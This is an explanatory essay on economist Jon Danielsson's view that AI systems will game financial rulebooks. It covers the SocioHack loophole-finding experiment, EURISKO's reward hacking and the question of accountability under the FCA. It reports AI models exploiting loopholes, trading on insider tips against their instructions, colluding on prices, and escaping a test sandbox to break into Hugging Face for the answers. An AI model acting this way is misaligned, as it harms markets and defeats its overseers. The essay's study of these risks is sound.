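# Jon Danielsson on AI misalignment and the gaming of financial rules

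## What Danielsson argues, and why regulators, banks and AI want different things

Governments regulate banks because what is most profitable for a bank can badly harm its customers or the whole economy. Banks look for ways around the rules to protect their profits, and did so long before computers. Jon Danielsson, a finance economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), argues that artificial intelligence makes this problem worse. A bank can give a program a goal such as profit, and the program may reach it in a way that the regulator, the public or the bank itself would have rejected. This is usually called misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what someone wants it to pursue. Whether a system is misaligned therefore depends on whose goals it is compared with, since the bank, the regulator and society already want different things.

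Danielsson (also written Jón Daníelsson) received his doctorate from Duke University in 1991 and is now Reader in Finance at the LSE and one of two directors of its Systemic Risk Centre. His argument about AI appears at length in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a June 2019 draft by Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019). The *Journal of Banking and Finance* published a reworked version under the same title (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022). *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, by Danielsson and Uthemann (2023, revised 2024), contains their fullest account of misalignment. Their *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) uses game theory to study how AI speeds up crises, and was published in the *Journal of Financial Stability* in 2025. That year they also wrote two policy papers, a May brief for SUERF, a European forum on money and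 finance, and a September paper on supervision for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Danielsson's latest statement is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the August 2026 edition of the slides that accompany his textbook.

### What the rules are for

Finance moves savings to people who can invest them, spreads risk, and lets workers save for a pension decades away. But banks fail and exploit their clients, and crises are extremely costly, so society accepts finance for its benefits and regulates it heavily. The rulebook is all the laws, regulations, standards and guidance that set out what a firm must and must not do. Among other things, it sets how much capital a bank must hold, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson says the purpose of regulation is to make risk measurable and keep it within limits the system can absorb.

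Danielsson divides financial regulation into two kinds. Microprudential regulation, as he uses the term, covers the day-to-day business of individual firms, including risk management, fraud and consumer protection, and even the font size in documents for unsophisticated customers. Many regulators would classify consumer protection separately. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole system stable by preventing crises and resolving those that still occur.

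The split matters for AI because a machine needs a goal, and only microprudential work has a clear one. A supervisor who checks for fraud sees thousands of similar cases, works from rules that hardly change from month to month, and can correct mistakes easily. A finance ministry in a banking collapse has almost none of these advantages. The typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, according to a database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, so most senior officials handle one in a career. The rules may also change during a crisis, as they did when Switzerland used emergency legislation during the collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023. A committee of experienced people can work with the instruction "keep the system stable" because they can debate what it means as events unfold, but a program cannot optimise it until somebody decides,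 for instance, how to weigh losses to the rich against losses to the poor.

### Supervisor and bank

Economists describe the relation between a supervisor and a bank as a principal–agent problem. The supervisor, as principal, depends on the bank, its agent, to serve its interests but cannot see everything the bank does. The supervisor wants savings to reach good investments without too much abuse of customers or too much danger of a crisis, while the bank wants to run a profitable business. Regulation is an attempt to make the bank's pursuit of profit serve the supervisor's aims.

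Danielsson and Uthemann think finance is a particularly hard case of this problem. One reason is that the contract between regulators and banks is incomplete. No rulebook can cover every situation a bank might face, because the behaviour being controlled is risk-taking, which creates situations that no supervisor anticipated.

Another difficulty is that nobody can observe risk directly. A supervisor can count a bank's cash but has to infer its risk from market movements using a statistical model, and different models give different answers. In the 2019 draft, Daníelsson and colleagues cite the Swiss franc's jump in value in January 2015. The most common risk models gave vastly different odds of so large a move. So when a bank loses a fortune, the supervisor often cannot tell whether it was reckless or unlucky, which makes recklessness hard to punish.

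Banks also expect governments to rescue them, either because of an explicit guarantee or by common assumption, and a bank that expects rescue can take risks at public expense. As an invented example, suppose a bet earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 150 with probability 0.1. It loses 6 on average (an expected gain of 9 minus an expected loss of 15), so society should want the bank to refuse it. But if the bank's owners can lose at most 20 and the state covers the other 130, the same bet earns the owners 7 on average, so they need not be wicked or mistaken to take it. Economists call this moral hazard, and Danielsson and Uthemann add that banks may behave in ways that make a bailout more likely.

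A bank's own aim also changes. By Danielsson's rough estimate, it maximises profit on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, with a crisis in sight, it tries to survive by selling assets and hoarding cash, which is sensible for one bank alone but ruinous when all banks do it at once.

None of this requires AI, which brings in a further relationship of the same kind, between the bank and its machine.

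### AI as a maximiser

Danielsson follows the textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell in defining AI as a rational maximising agent, a system that chooses whatever action best serves a given objective, so far as it understands its surroundings. Advice counts as action, so a program that ranks options for a human manager meets the definition. For Danielsson, this definition separates AI from ordinary statistics and machine learning, which produce numbers that people use to make decisions.

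Daníelsson prefers this picture because it "resonates with how economists think", as he put it in *AI and financial stability* (2025), a talk to a conference on banking supervision. Economists already model firms and consumers as maximisers, so the machine can take the banker's place in the theory, with its own objectives and hidden actions. Saying that such a machine "wants" an outcome means only that its training and instructions lead it to select that outcome, so the argument does not require it to have desires.

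This argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI by definition pursues its stated objective and nothing else. If so, trouble over badly stated objectives follows almost automatically. The assumption fits a trading program that learns by trial and error to raise a profit figure. It fits a chatbot less obviously, because a language model first learns to predict text and is only later trained toward particular goals. Danielsson's answer, as far as he gives one, is that generative AI gets most of the attention while other types can matter more in finance. That may be true, but his examples of AI misbehaving rely heavily on language models.

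### The four channels of harm

Danielsson and Uthemann describe four channels through which AI can destabilise the financial system. The first is malicious use, in which people use AI to bypass controls or manipulate markets. Most of them will be bank employees careful to stay within the law, but criminals and hostile states will do it too. The second is misinformed use, in which people rely on AI for problems it handles badly after coming to trust it on easy ones. The third is misalignment, a mismatch between the behaviour of AI systems and the objectives of their owners or of the financial authorities. The fourth is market structure. Many firms depend on a few AI and data vendors, so they share blind spots and tend to sell at the same time.

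Malicious use and misalignment overlap. A trader who tells a program to maximise profit, and does not ask how, may get market manipulation without requesting it. Danielsson and Uthemann discuss this case under malicious use, but it would fit equally well under misalignment.

Danielsson and Uthemann again start from incomplete contracts when they define misalignment. Nobody can write down everything an AI system has to respect, just as no legislator can write down everything a bank ought to do, so the best solution to the stated problem may be a bad solution to the real one. Sometimes the bank that runs the system is harmed, and in other cases the bank does well while everybody else is harmed. As an example of the second case, they cite experiments by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which separate pricing algorithms, each aiming only for profit, quickly settled on collusive prices.

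They also include harm that arises when many programs interact. On 19 October 1987 US share prices fell about 23% in a day, as trading programs sold because prices were falling and so pushed them down further. Calling this misalignment stretches the word, because each program did roughly what its owner had set it up to do, and the damage came from all of them selling together. One could call it misalignment with society's wishes, but it is also the old conflict between individual and collective interest, and matching each program more closely to its owner's wishes would not have prevented it.

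### The cost left out of the formula

The 2019 draft contains a formal version of the problem, only a few lines long. Daníelsson and colleagues imagine telling a machine to minimise f(x), where x is whatever the machine chooses and f(x) is the cost that follows. What they really want to keep low is

U(x, z) = f(x) + z

where z is a further cost that they either did not know about or found too complicated to spell out. (Economists normally use U for something they want more of; here lower is better.) The machine brings f(x) down and may push z up in doing so. In their example it works for a regulator, not for a bank.

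Suppose the regulator's AI must choose between two policies. Let f be the losses of the banks it supervises, and z the losses in funds nobody asked it to watch.

| | f, the stated cost | z, the cost left out | U = f + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Option B | 8 | 20 | 28 |

The machine picks B, because 8 is less than 10. The regulator, seeing the last column, would have picked A by a wide margin.

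The draft has the machine minimising f(x) "at the cost of maximising z", which overstates things, because the machine simply gives z no weight. Ignoring z can do harm only if z depends on the choice of x, which the formula doesn't show. If z were the same under both options, the one with the lower f would also have the lower total. The harm arises when lowering f raises z by a larger amount, as in this example, where lowering f by 2 raises z by 19.

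A more capable machine can make this worse. A program able to find only option A would have done fine. One that searches further finds B, and one that searches further still might find an option C with f = 7 and z = 60. This is one way to read Danielsson and Uthemann's remark that AI raises systemic risk through its strength and efficiency. Where low f and low z go together, more search gives better answers, and this is probably true of much microprudential work.

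The same arithmetic applies to a bank's AI, with one added step that is not in the 2019 draft. Let f now be the bank's stated costs, and suppose that of the 20 left out under option B, 1 falls on the bank and 19 on everyone else. Under option A, the bank bears all of the 1 left out. The bank's total is then 9 for B and 11 for A. A machine that served the bank's wishes perfectly would therefore still choose B, and the bank would be content with that, but the regulator would have the same complaint as before.

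### Whether people do better

Danielsson claims that a human regulator who started with the same goal, f(x), would learn along the way that z matters too and would revise the goal. The published article keeps this reasoning but drops the formula. Danielsson and colleagues argue that "AI has no values, only objectives," whereas people can update their objectives through established political processes, and others can trust them to do so because they share values and an understanding of the world.

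Human regulators have a worse record than this suggests, as the 2019 draft's own examples show. During the Great Depression the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, focused on inflation and moral hazard and ignored deflation and failing banks. Before 2007, central banks focused on monetary policy and neglected financial stability. In both cases people overlooked z until it had done enormous damage. They did change the goal afterwards, and being able to do so is valuable, but a regulator who can do that can also change a machine's goal, as long as the regulator still controls the machine.

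The other half of the claim, that a machine has to be told what any person knows, is dated. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, and they pick up much that people never bother to state. Danielsson and Uthemann asked ChatGPT whether admirals may sink their own ships, the trick by which a 1980s program called EURISKO won a naval wargame, and got a well-grounded and nuanced answer. They say they do not know whether the answer would have been the same if ChatGPT had not seen the story. The test proves little, because the story is famous and was probably in the training text. Still, it would be surprising if the answer depended on it, since a model hardly needs the EURISKO story to infer that navies don't want to drown their own sailors.

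An AI can know about z without giving it weight. In an experiment that Danielsson cites often, a language model traded on an illegal stock tip although its instructions ruled out insider trading. His August 2026 slides add a case from July 2026, when OpenAI tested hacking ability without the filters that block high-risk cyber activity. Two models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Models that capable could surely have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong, but their broad knowledge of human norms was evidently not enough to prevent it. Because the filters were missing, the case is a poor guide to how often a bank's system would do anything similar.

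In December 2025 Daníelsson still held that AI needs clearer objectives than a human does, because it lacks context and hallucinates (presents invented things as fact). For everyday supervision, this now looks too pessimistic about context, since most of what a supervisor cares about is in print somewhere. It looks more plausible for a severe crisis, when the harm that matters may be one nobody has written about. But human officials will not have that harm in mind either, so the comparison depends on whether they or the AI would notice it sooner.

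People may be unable to notice misalignment in the first place. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that delegating to AI is more than the familiar principal–agent problem. He says AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to interpret how the agents decide, so nobody can detect the misalignment or write a contract against it. Danielsson also warns that a machine's internal picture of the financial system may become unintelligible to the people who run it. But his illustration assumes that a person will recognise z once it appears. If Brunnermeier is right, a regulator could keep looking at the 8 and never find the 20.

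## How AI can exploit the rulebook

In Danielsson's first account of how banks would exploit AI, as in the f(x) example, the AI worked for the regulator. In the 2019 draft, Danielsson and colleagues worried that banks would use "optimisation against the system" on an AI supervisor, meaning that they would search for the actions that profit most from how rules and regulators work. By 2025, his account had the bank using AI to search the rules and people enforcing them.

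### The 2019 worry

Companies that run AI among hostile users usually keep its workings secret, change it constantly, experiment on users and add some randomness, so that nobody can predict exactly what it will do. Daníelsson and colleagues pointed out that a financial supervisor can do hardly any of this, because its rules have to be open, fair and relatively stable. If it made decisions at random, for example, a bank that was refused could reasonably object when an identical bank was approved.

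An AI supervisor's speed adds to the problem. Suppose a bank wants to know how much risk it can pack into a product before the supervisor objects. A human supervisor takes days to answer, so the bank asks only a few questions. An AI supervisor that replied in seconds would let the bank submit thousands of slightly different versions and find the exact point at which it objects. Human supervisors are also a little erratic, which accidentally protects them from this kind of probing, but few people would accept an AI supervisor programmed to be erratic.

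An AI supervisor would also learn from data that go out of date as soon as it acts on them. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Danielsson and Uthemann's 2024 paper gives a related example. In the decades before 1970, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Governments tried to use this pattern to lower unemployment through higher inflation, but workers and firms changed how they set wages and prices, so inflation rose and unemployment did not fall.

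Bank capital can fail as a signal in the same way. If banks with plenty of capital rarely fail, a regulator may set a minimum, and banks then manage the reported figure until it no longer separates safe banks from unsafe ones. Danielsson and Uthemann note that before the 2008 crisis, the reported capital of institutions that later failed gave no sign of trouble. A regulator's AI could in principle learn how banks react by trying out policies, but Danielsson and colleagues thought legal objections alone would prevent such experiments on the financial system.

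### How the roles switched

The AI supervisor described in the 2019 draft does not exist yet. In his August 2026 slides, Danielsson describes supervision as still largely human, with people reading PDF reports, inspecting banks and talking to staff. Banks have adopted AI faster because a bank that shuns it earns less and pays its managers less. Supervisors don't face that pressure, and procurement rules and old habits slow them down, although they have data that no single bank has.

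Danielsson's newer argument is that the microprudential rulebook is "an unusually good target for AI to optimise against" because it is public and changes slowly. Macroprudential aims are too vague and changeable to be much of a target. The clarity that makes everyday supervision suitable for AI also makes it easier to game.

A bank's program searches for the most profitable positions that satisfy every rule. Nobody has to tell it to evade anything. If capital is expensive and the program's goal is profit, positions that need less capital score better. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring an activity so that the same economic position meets lighter rules. In their September 2025 paper for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of classifying loans so that they need as little capital as possible while carrying more risk. In his slides,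 Danielsson adds the example of a portfolio that passes a stress test (a check on whether a bank would survive an imagined crisis) although its underlying risk has not changed. In 2026, he used the term "adversarial compliance" for gaming that stays within the law while defeating its purpose.

The same systems also write the reports that supervisors read. If a system has arranged the bank's business around the figures the rules require, those figures will make the bank look safer than it is, even if they are accurate.

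Danielsson finally extends the argument from one bank to the whole system. Firms use similar AI, so they may find similar gaps in the rules and build up similar exposures that stay hidden until markets fall and the firms all lose money together. A supervisor using the same model might also miss the exposures, and might take the agreement between the banks' reports as confirmation that nothing is wrong.

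This step is the least certain. Two banks with the same software still have different customers, balance sheets and tax positions, so the most profitable gap in the rules for one may be useless to the other. Rajan's *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, a response at the 2026 Jackson Hole meeting, also cites work by Anand and colleagues in which differences in design and training weaken coordination between AI systems.

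### The leverage ratio

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) give one brief example in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total exposures, with little regard to how risky each one is. They suggest that AI could find economically equivalent forms of leverage that the ratio treats differently, perhaps by using derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset).

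They give no figures, so these are invented. A bank has capital of 4 and assets of 100, a ratio of 4%. Its assets include shares worth 20. The bank sells them, uses the cash to repay 20 of its debts, and signs a contract under which another party pays it any gain on the shares and it pays that party any loss. Suppose the rule counts this contract as an exposure of 2. The total is now 82, so the ratio rises to about 4.9%. The bank looks safer, but a 10% fall in the shares still costs it 2.

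If the minimum is 4%, the bank now has room to borrow another 18 and buy more assets. The last column of the table shows what happens if everything the bank is exposed to falls by 3.5%.

| | Counted exposure | Actual exposure | Reported ratio | Loss from a 3.5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 4.0% | 3.5 |
| After the switch | 82 | 100 | 4.9% | 3.5 |
| After growing again | 100 | 118 | 4.0% | 4.13 |

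At the start, the bank would have survived the fall with 0.5 of capital left. After growing again, it reports the same 4% but fails.

Two things make this harder in practice. Under Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, the charge for a derivative depends on the type of contract, and the saving would be far smaller for some credit derivatives. The bank also needs someone to take the other side of the contract. If that is another bank, it will probably buy the shares to protect itself, which raises its own counted exposure. The exposure drops out of the banking system's count only if the other party is outside the rule, as a hedge fund might be.

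### EURISKO

Danielsson's favourite example of a program exploiting rules is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered in a wargame in 1981. It easily beat its human competitors by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could outmanoeuvre theirs. The rules allowed this, presumably because their designers never imagined that a player would want to do it. Danielsson and Uthemann call it an early case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

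The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again by finding new loopholes. Danielsson's 2019 draft describes two wins, while the 2024 paper describes three. According to the later version, the organisers stopped the wins only by telling Lenat that he and his program were not welcome. Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules, unrealistic loopholes" rather than fundamental principles of fleet design.

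The interactions between rules matter most for finance. Each rule in the game may have been sensible by itself, and a bank rulebook has far more rules that can combine in ways nobody checked. A supervisor can't ban the banks, as the organisers effectively banned Lenat. But Danielsson counts supervisory judgement, which a game's rules lack, as part of the rulebook, and an experienced official who noticed a bank exploiting such a combination could object even if no rule forbade it. Adversarial compliance works only if the official doesn't notice, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that AI-written reports will hide what the bank is doing.

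### An experiment with 72 rulebooks

EURISKO exploited the rules of a game. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would do the same to rules closer to real ones. Their test, SocioHack, consists of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those cases in invented worlds.

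The main model they trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that anyone can download. It reads the rules, its own role and how the simulator will score the outcome, then writes several plans in ordinary language. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turns each plan into predefined actions, works out their consequences from a fixed description of the simulated world, and scores the outcome.

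The researchers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that plans with high rewards become more likely. A plan gets no reward if it is garbled or breaks a patch, which is a rule added during training. Otherwise it gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the plans in its group. After each round the system adds a patch to close every successful loophole, so the model has to find another way to score.

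Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that leave the model unchanged. One-shot sampling generates many plans at once, repeated prompting gives the model the growing list of patches, and evolutionary prompting combines and mutates earlier plans. In the table, recall is the share of known loopholes that a method found, and precision is the share of its plans that matched a known loophole.

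| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training clearly helped on the real rules, but the untrained model had already found more than half of the loopholes when asked for enough plans. On the other two sets, training did no better than the best alternative. The model therefore had most of the ability before training. This is arguably more worrying for supervisors, because a bank would not need to train anything.

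Some of these results may reflect memorization, because the real loopholes are public history and could have been in the model's training data. Memorization is less likely in the invented worlds, where every method also found more than half of the loopholes, although the researchers had made sure that those loopholes could be found.

Two other results come close to what Danielsson fears. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the rule systems, later plans often reused an old trick, adapted to the wording of the patch against it. When they asked the model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found, so a bank that relied on its AI to check its own plans would miss most of them.

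Liu and colleagues' claim that the hacking "naturally emerges" is too strong. Their setup gives a model extra reward for beating every earlier plan, while patches close each route already used. This pushes the model towards new loopholes about as strongly as possible without asking for them. A profit target pushes a bank's program in a similar direction, but the bank also has lawyers and a reputation to protect.

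The scores also come from a language model's assessment of a simplified world. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge on 93 of 100 sampled matches between plans and loopholes, but that does not show that a plan would work, or be lawful, outside the simulator. Liu and colleagues accept this. They present their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not estimate economic damage.

### Old tricks and cheaper compliance

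Banks gamed capital rules for decades without AI, as Danielsson and Uthemann's pre-2008 example shows. Rajan raises a similar doubt about Brunnermeier's paper, asking whether AI makes a qualitative difference when people and markets are already complicated enough.

AI may lead banks to exploit more gaps in the rules simply by lowering the cost of finding them. Suppose a gap is worth 1 million to a bank, but a team of lawyers and traders would need 3 million to find it. The bank would leave it alone. If a program could find it for 50,000, the bank would exploit it, along with many smaller gaps that were previously too expensive to look for. Supervisors would then face many more small evasions, at more banks.

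AI also makes it cheaper to obey the rules. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) forecast that AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. They write mainly about rules for AI companies, but they also cite an estimate that fighting financial crime costs firms in the United States and Canada $61 billion a year. Banks mostly want to obey the rules on financial crime but struggle with the volume of work, so making compliance cheaper should improve it.

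O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the substantive cost of changing what a firm does. With capital rules, AI can fill in the forms, but the bank in the example still has to find 4 of its owners' money for every 100 of exposure, and that is the cost it wants to avoid. *The Political Economy of AI-Driven Financial Supervision* predicts that AI will also lower supervisors' enforcement costs, while giving technologically advanced firms more chances to game the system.

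No central bank or supervisor appears to have published a case from 2025 or 2026 in which a bank's AI found and used a gap in the capital rules. In their paper for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann insist that the risks "are not theoretical", but they support this with the laboratory experiment on insider trading. The program in that experiment broke the law, so it provides little evidence about AI gaming the rules legally.

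Successful gaming would be hard to see, so the lack of known cases neither refutes nor supports the argument. In the leverage example, the bank's reported ratio rises from 4% to 4.9% while its losses in a falling market stay the same. Supervisors could check whether this pattern is more common at banks that use AI heavily.

### Tests and direct links

One remedy in the 2024 paper is to test a bank's AI on benchmark tasks drawn from everyday regulation. Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks to optimise against the tests as well, so they suggest designing them with "constructive ambiguity" to keep banks from knowing exactly what they contain. But a bank that fails will want to know why, and may have a right to appeal, so banks will learn something about the next test from each one.

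Simpler rules are another option. Danielsson and Uthemann note that banking authorities have been moving away from banks' own risk models towards simple buffers. Brunnermeier also wants simpler regulation, the journalist Ann Saphir reported. Fewer rules mean fewer of the interactions that EURISKO exploited. But the leverage ratio is already about as simple as bank rules get, and its bluntness makes switching into derivatives profitable.

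The more ambitious proposal is to connect the supervisor's AI directly to the banks' AI. In their May 2025 brief, Danielsson and Uthemann explain that a supervisor's system could then check compliance and test how a bank's system would react to a new rule or a market shock, without the bank handing over its data. Danielsson suggested in December 2025 that the supervisor's system might also query the bank's AI about how it decides on a loan application. For a crisis, Danielsson and Uthemann propose that the supervisor's system query every bank about how it would respond to an intervention, add up the answers, send back the result and repeat the process. The Bank of England ran a slower exercise of this kind in 2024, using people instead of AI and two rounds of responses.

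These links revive part of the 2019 worry that banks could easily exploit an AI regulator. In the draft that raised it, Daníelsson and colleagues also predicted that AI engines in banks and agencies would carry out supervision by talking to each other. In the newer proposal the supervisor asks the questions, so a bank cannot simply send thousands of its own. But the questions reveal what the supervisor is looking for, and the bank's system could learn which answers end the questioning. In the 2024 paper, the supervisor's AI also gives banks routine compliance advice, which makes it almost exactly the kind of system that answers banks' questions in seconds.

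Supervisors have a better defence than the 2019 draft suggested. Rules have to be the same for everyone, but inspections can differ from bank to bank. Tax offices choose some returns to audit at random, and few people think this makes tax law unfair. A supervisor could also pick its questions at random, and later compare the answers with what the bank did. This would help less if the supervisor and the bank rented the same model from the same company, as Danielsson expects many of them to. The bank could then test its answers on its own copy before the supervisor asked anything.

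## Who answers for an AI's decisions

A supervisor that catches a bank's AI breaking a rule has to decide whom to punish. Danielsson thinks AI makes this much harder, because punishment has no effect on a program and several companies and people influence what it does. British regulators say the bank and its managers are responsible whatever tools they use.

### Controlling the bank and its machine

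A supervisor cannot watch every trade, so it relies partly on penalizing those it catches breaking the rules. AI adds a stage of control, because Danielsson says in his August 2026 slides that the supervisor must control the firm and the firm must control its AI. In their 2024 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann write that a supervisor has the same problem controlling any AI of its own. They expect a machine to be harder to control than a banker because it has "more hidden actions at its disposal", meaning it can do more things its owner doesn't see.

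Danielsson argues that the usual threats fail at the second stage, since an AI "does not fear jail or losing a bonus". That is true, but a penalty can still work if the bank fears it, just as a speeding fine works because the driver fears it. A bank that expects to pay for its program's misconduct has a reason to test the program, limit what it can trade, or leave it switched off. In his 2025 column *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson says more carefully that penalties "lose traction" when banks delegate key decisions.

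A bank can also write the penalty into the program's goal, but this may not be enough. Suppose a forbidden trade earns 1 million, the supervisor catches one such trade in 20, and the fine is 10 million. The expected fine is 0.5 million, so a program that maximises profit minus expected fines will make the trade. A human trader facing the same odds might hold back for fear of prison, or because they think cheating is wrong. The bank could forbid the trade, but a ban did not stop the model in the insider-trading experiment.

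Penalties therefore still give a bank a reason to control its AI, but they don't give it the ability to do so. They never worked perfectly on people either. Danielsson and Uthemann note that societies have even executed failed bankers without solving the problem.

### A trading system disrupts a market

In an invented case, a bank rents a trading program from a vendor, which built it on an AI developer's general-purpose model. The bank's head of trading approves it for government bonds and sets it to maximise profit within a daily loss limit. The program sells heavily, which sets off selling by other firms' programs. The price falls 4%, and the program buys the bonds back more cheaply. The bank makes 30 million and pension funds that had to sell at the bottom lose far more, though nobody at the bank asked for this.

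In their September 2025 paper for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann say that responsibility could fall on the firm, its executives, the vendor or the developers. They think it would be difficult, and probably impossible, to tell which is to blame. The bank ran the program and kept the profit, but it can cite the vendor's assurances. The head of trading can show that the program passed its tests and never exceeded its loss limit. The vendor can reply that the bank chose the goal. The developer may not have known that anyone was using its model to trade bonds.

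An investigator would struggle to check these stories. The design is proprietary, so the bank cannot show how the program works, and the vendor will resist disclosing it. The sale came from numbers that passed through the network in a fraction of a second, and probably nobody saved them, so the audit trail may be just a list of orders and times. The investigator could ask the program why it sold, but Daníelsson warned in December 2025 that such explanations are "partial and often incorrect and misleading".

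Danielsson and Uthemann fear that enforcement will then punish the wrong people or encourage firms to keep their systems opaque. If detailed logs helped convict one head of trading, the next one would have a reason to keep fewer logs.

Supervisors could prevent some of this by requiring banks to save the exact version of each program, along with its instructions, inputs and test results. These records could show whether the head of trading had asked for such behaviour or had already seen it in testing. They would not reveal why the network sold, but that often matters less for deciding blame.

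### Deniability

Danielsson and Uthemann warn of "a new layer of deniability" in their 2024 paper. If the head of trading had secretly told the program to push the price down, or had seen it do so in tests and kept quiet, the trades would look the same from outside, and the bank could still call them an accident. A prosecutor can charge a rogue trader but not a rogue program, and the bank may profit in the meantime. Danielsson and Uthemann expect this to last at least until the law catches up.

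Denial helps most where the law requires intent. If a rule makes the bank liable for its trades whatever it intended, blaming the program comes close to admitting liability. AI could even make it harder for the bank to escape blame. After a scandal with a human trader, a bank can dismiss the trader and present itself as the victim, but it would look foolish claiming to be the victim of its own software. Deniability is more useful to the head of trading, whose punishment is likely to depend on what they knew or should have known.

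### Firms and named managers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. On 24 November 2026 it reminded firms using agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, that their existing obligations still rest with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The FCA's guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), also covers technology providers and social media platforms.

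The FCA does not intend to write rules specifically for AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). It relies partly on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named people answerable for particular parts of a firm. If a breach occurs in one of those parts, the regulator can punish the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In December 2025 the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator would use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). So in the bond case, the supervisor would start with the bank and its head of trading, and the bank could pursue the vendor.

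Regulators have dealt with runaway trading software before. In 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. The software wasn't AI, and its fault was easier to trace than a neural network's would be. But a regulator can prove that a firm's controls were inadequate without knowing why a program placed each order.

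This largely settles who is legally responsible, but it does not resolve Danielsson and Uthemann's complaint that individual bankers are already very hard to hold to account. It is also hard for managers to know what counts as a reasonable step when nobody can follow how the program decides. The FCA's David Geale has said that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, in remarks the House of Commons Treasury Committee published in January 2026. The committee also asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers, according to Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a software vendor's blog post.

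In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. The lawyer David Rundle objected in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He also sees a gap in senior managers' accountability.

The Mills Review, the FCA's study of advanced AI in retail finance, comes partway to Danielsson's position. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review found the current framework a strong foundation but expected the managers' regime to come under growing pressure as AI begins to act on its own. The review also describes accountability as increasingly complex between firms, senior managers, technology suppliers and model developers, according to Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review*. Danielsson and Uthemann list almost exactly the same parties. But the review left out wholesale markets,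 except for effects that spill over into retail, according to Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. It therefore did not directly address cases like the bond trades.

### Humans in the loop

A manager who wanted to show that they had taken reasonable steps might begin by keeping a person in charge. Daníelsson distinguishes a human "in the loop", who makes every decision with AI's help, from a human "on the loop", who supervises while the AI operates and can step in. In December 2025 he thought finance still mostly kept humans in the loop but was moving towards having them on the loop.

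In their May 2025 brief, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that people cannot effectively oversee AI working at machine speed, and that in competitive markets the firms that remove people gain an advantage. If an AI completed a series of bond trades in 90 seconds, a supervisor at the bank might notice them only afterwards. Danielsson therefore considers a firm's promise always to keep a human in the loop "usually not credible" if removing the human would save enough money.

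Danielsson and Uthemann think human approval could make a crisis worse. If a bank's AI predicts that the central bank will respond too slowly, selling at once looks safer than waiting. They want central banks to set up emergency lending that starts automatically when markets cross agreed thresholds.

When decisions are slower, a person may formally decide but have only one real option. In the 2024 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann imagine an AI that offers officials a choice between something sensible and something disastrous. A bank employee in that position might take the blame for a decision he or she had no practical way to check.

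Some evidence suggests that financial firms have been slow to let AI make decisions without human involvement. A joint report by the Bank of England and the FCA found that about 2% of AI uses involved autonomous decisions, according to The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale*. The share has probably grown since, as banks have been testing AI agents.

The argument from competition also depends on each bank choosing for itself. If a regulator required human approval for certain decisions at every bank, a bank would lose nothing to its domestic rivals by waiting for it, though it might lose business to foreign ones. Speed is harder to deal with, but a limit on how much a program can sell per minute works without human supervision.

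### Explanations

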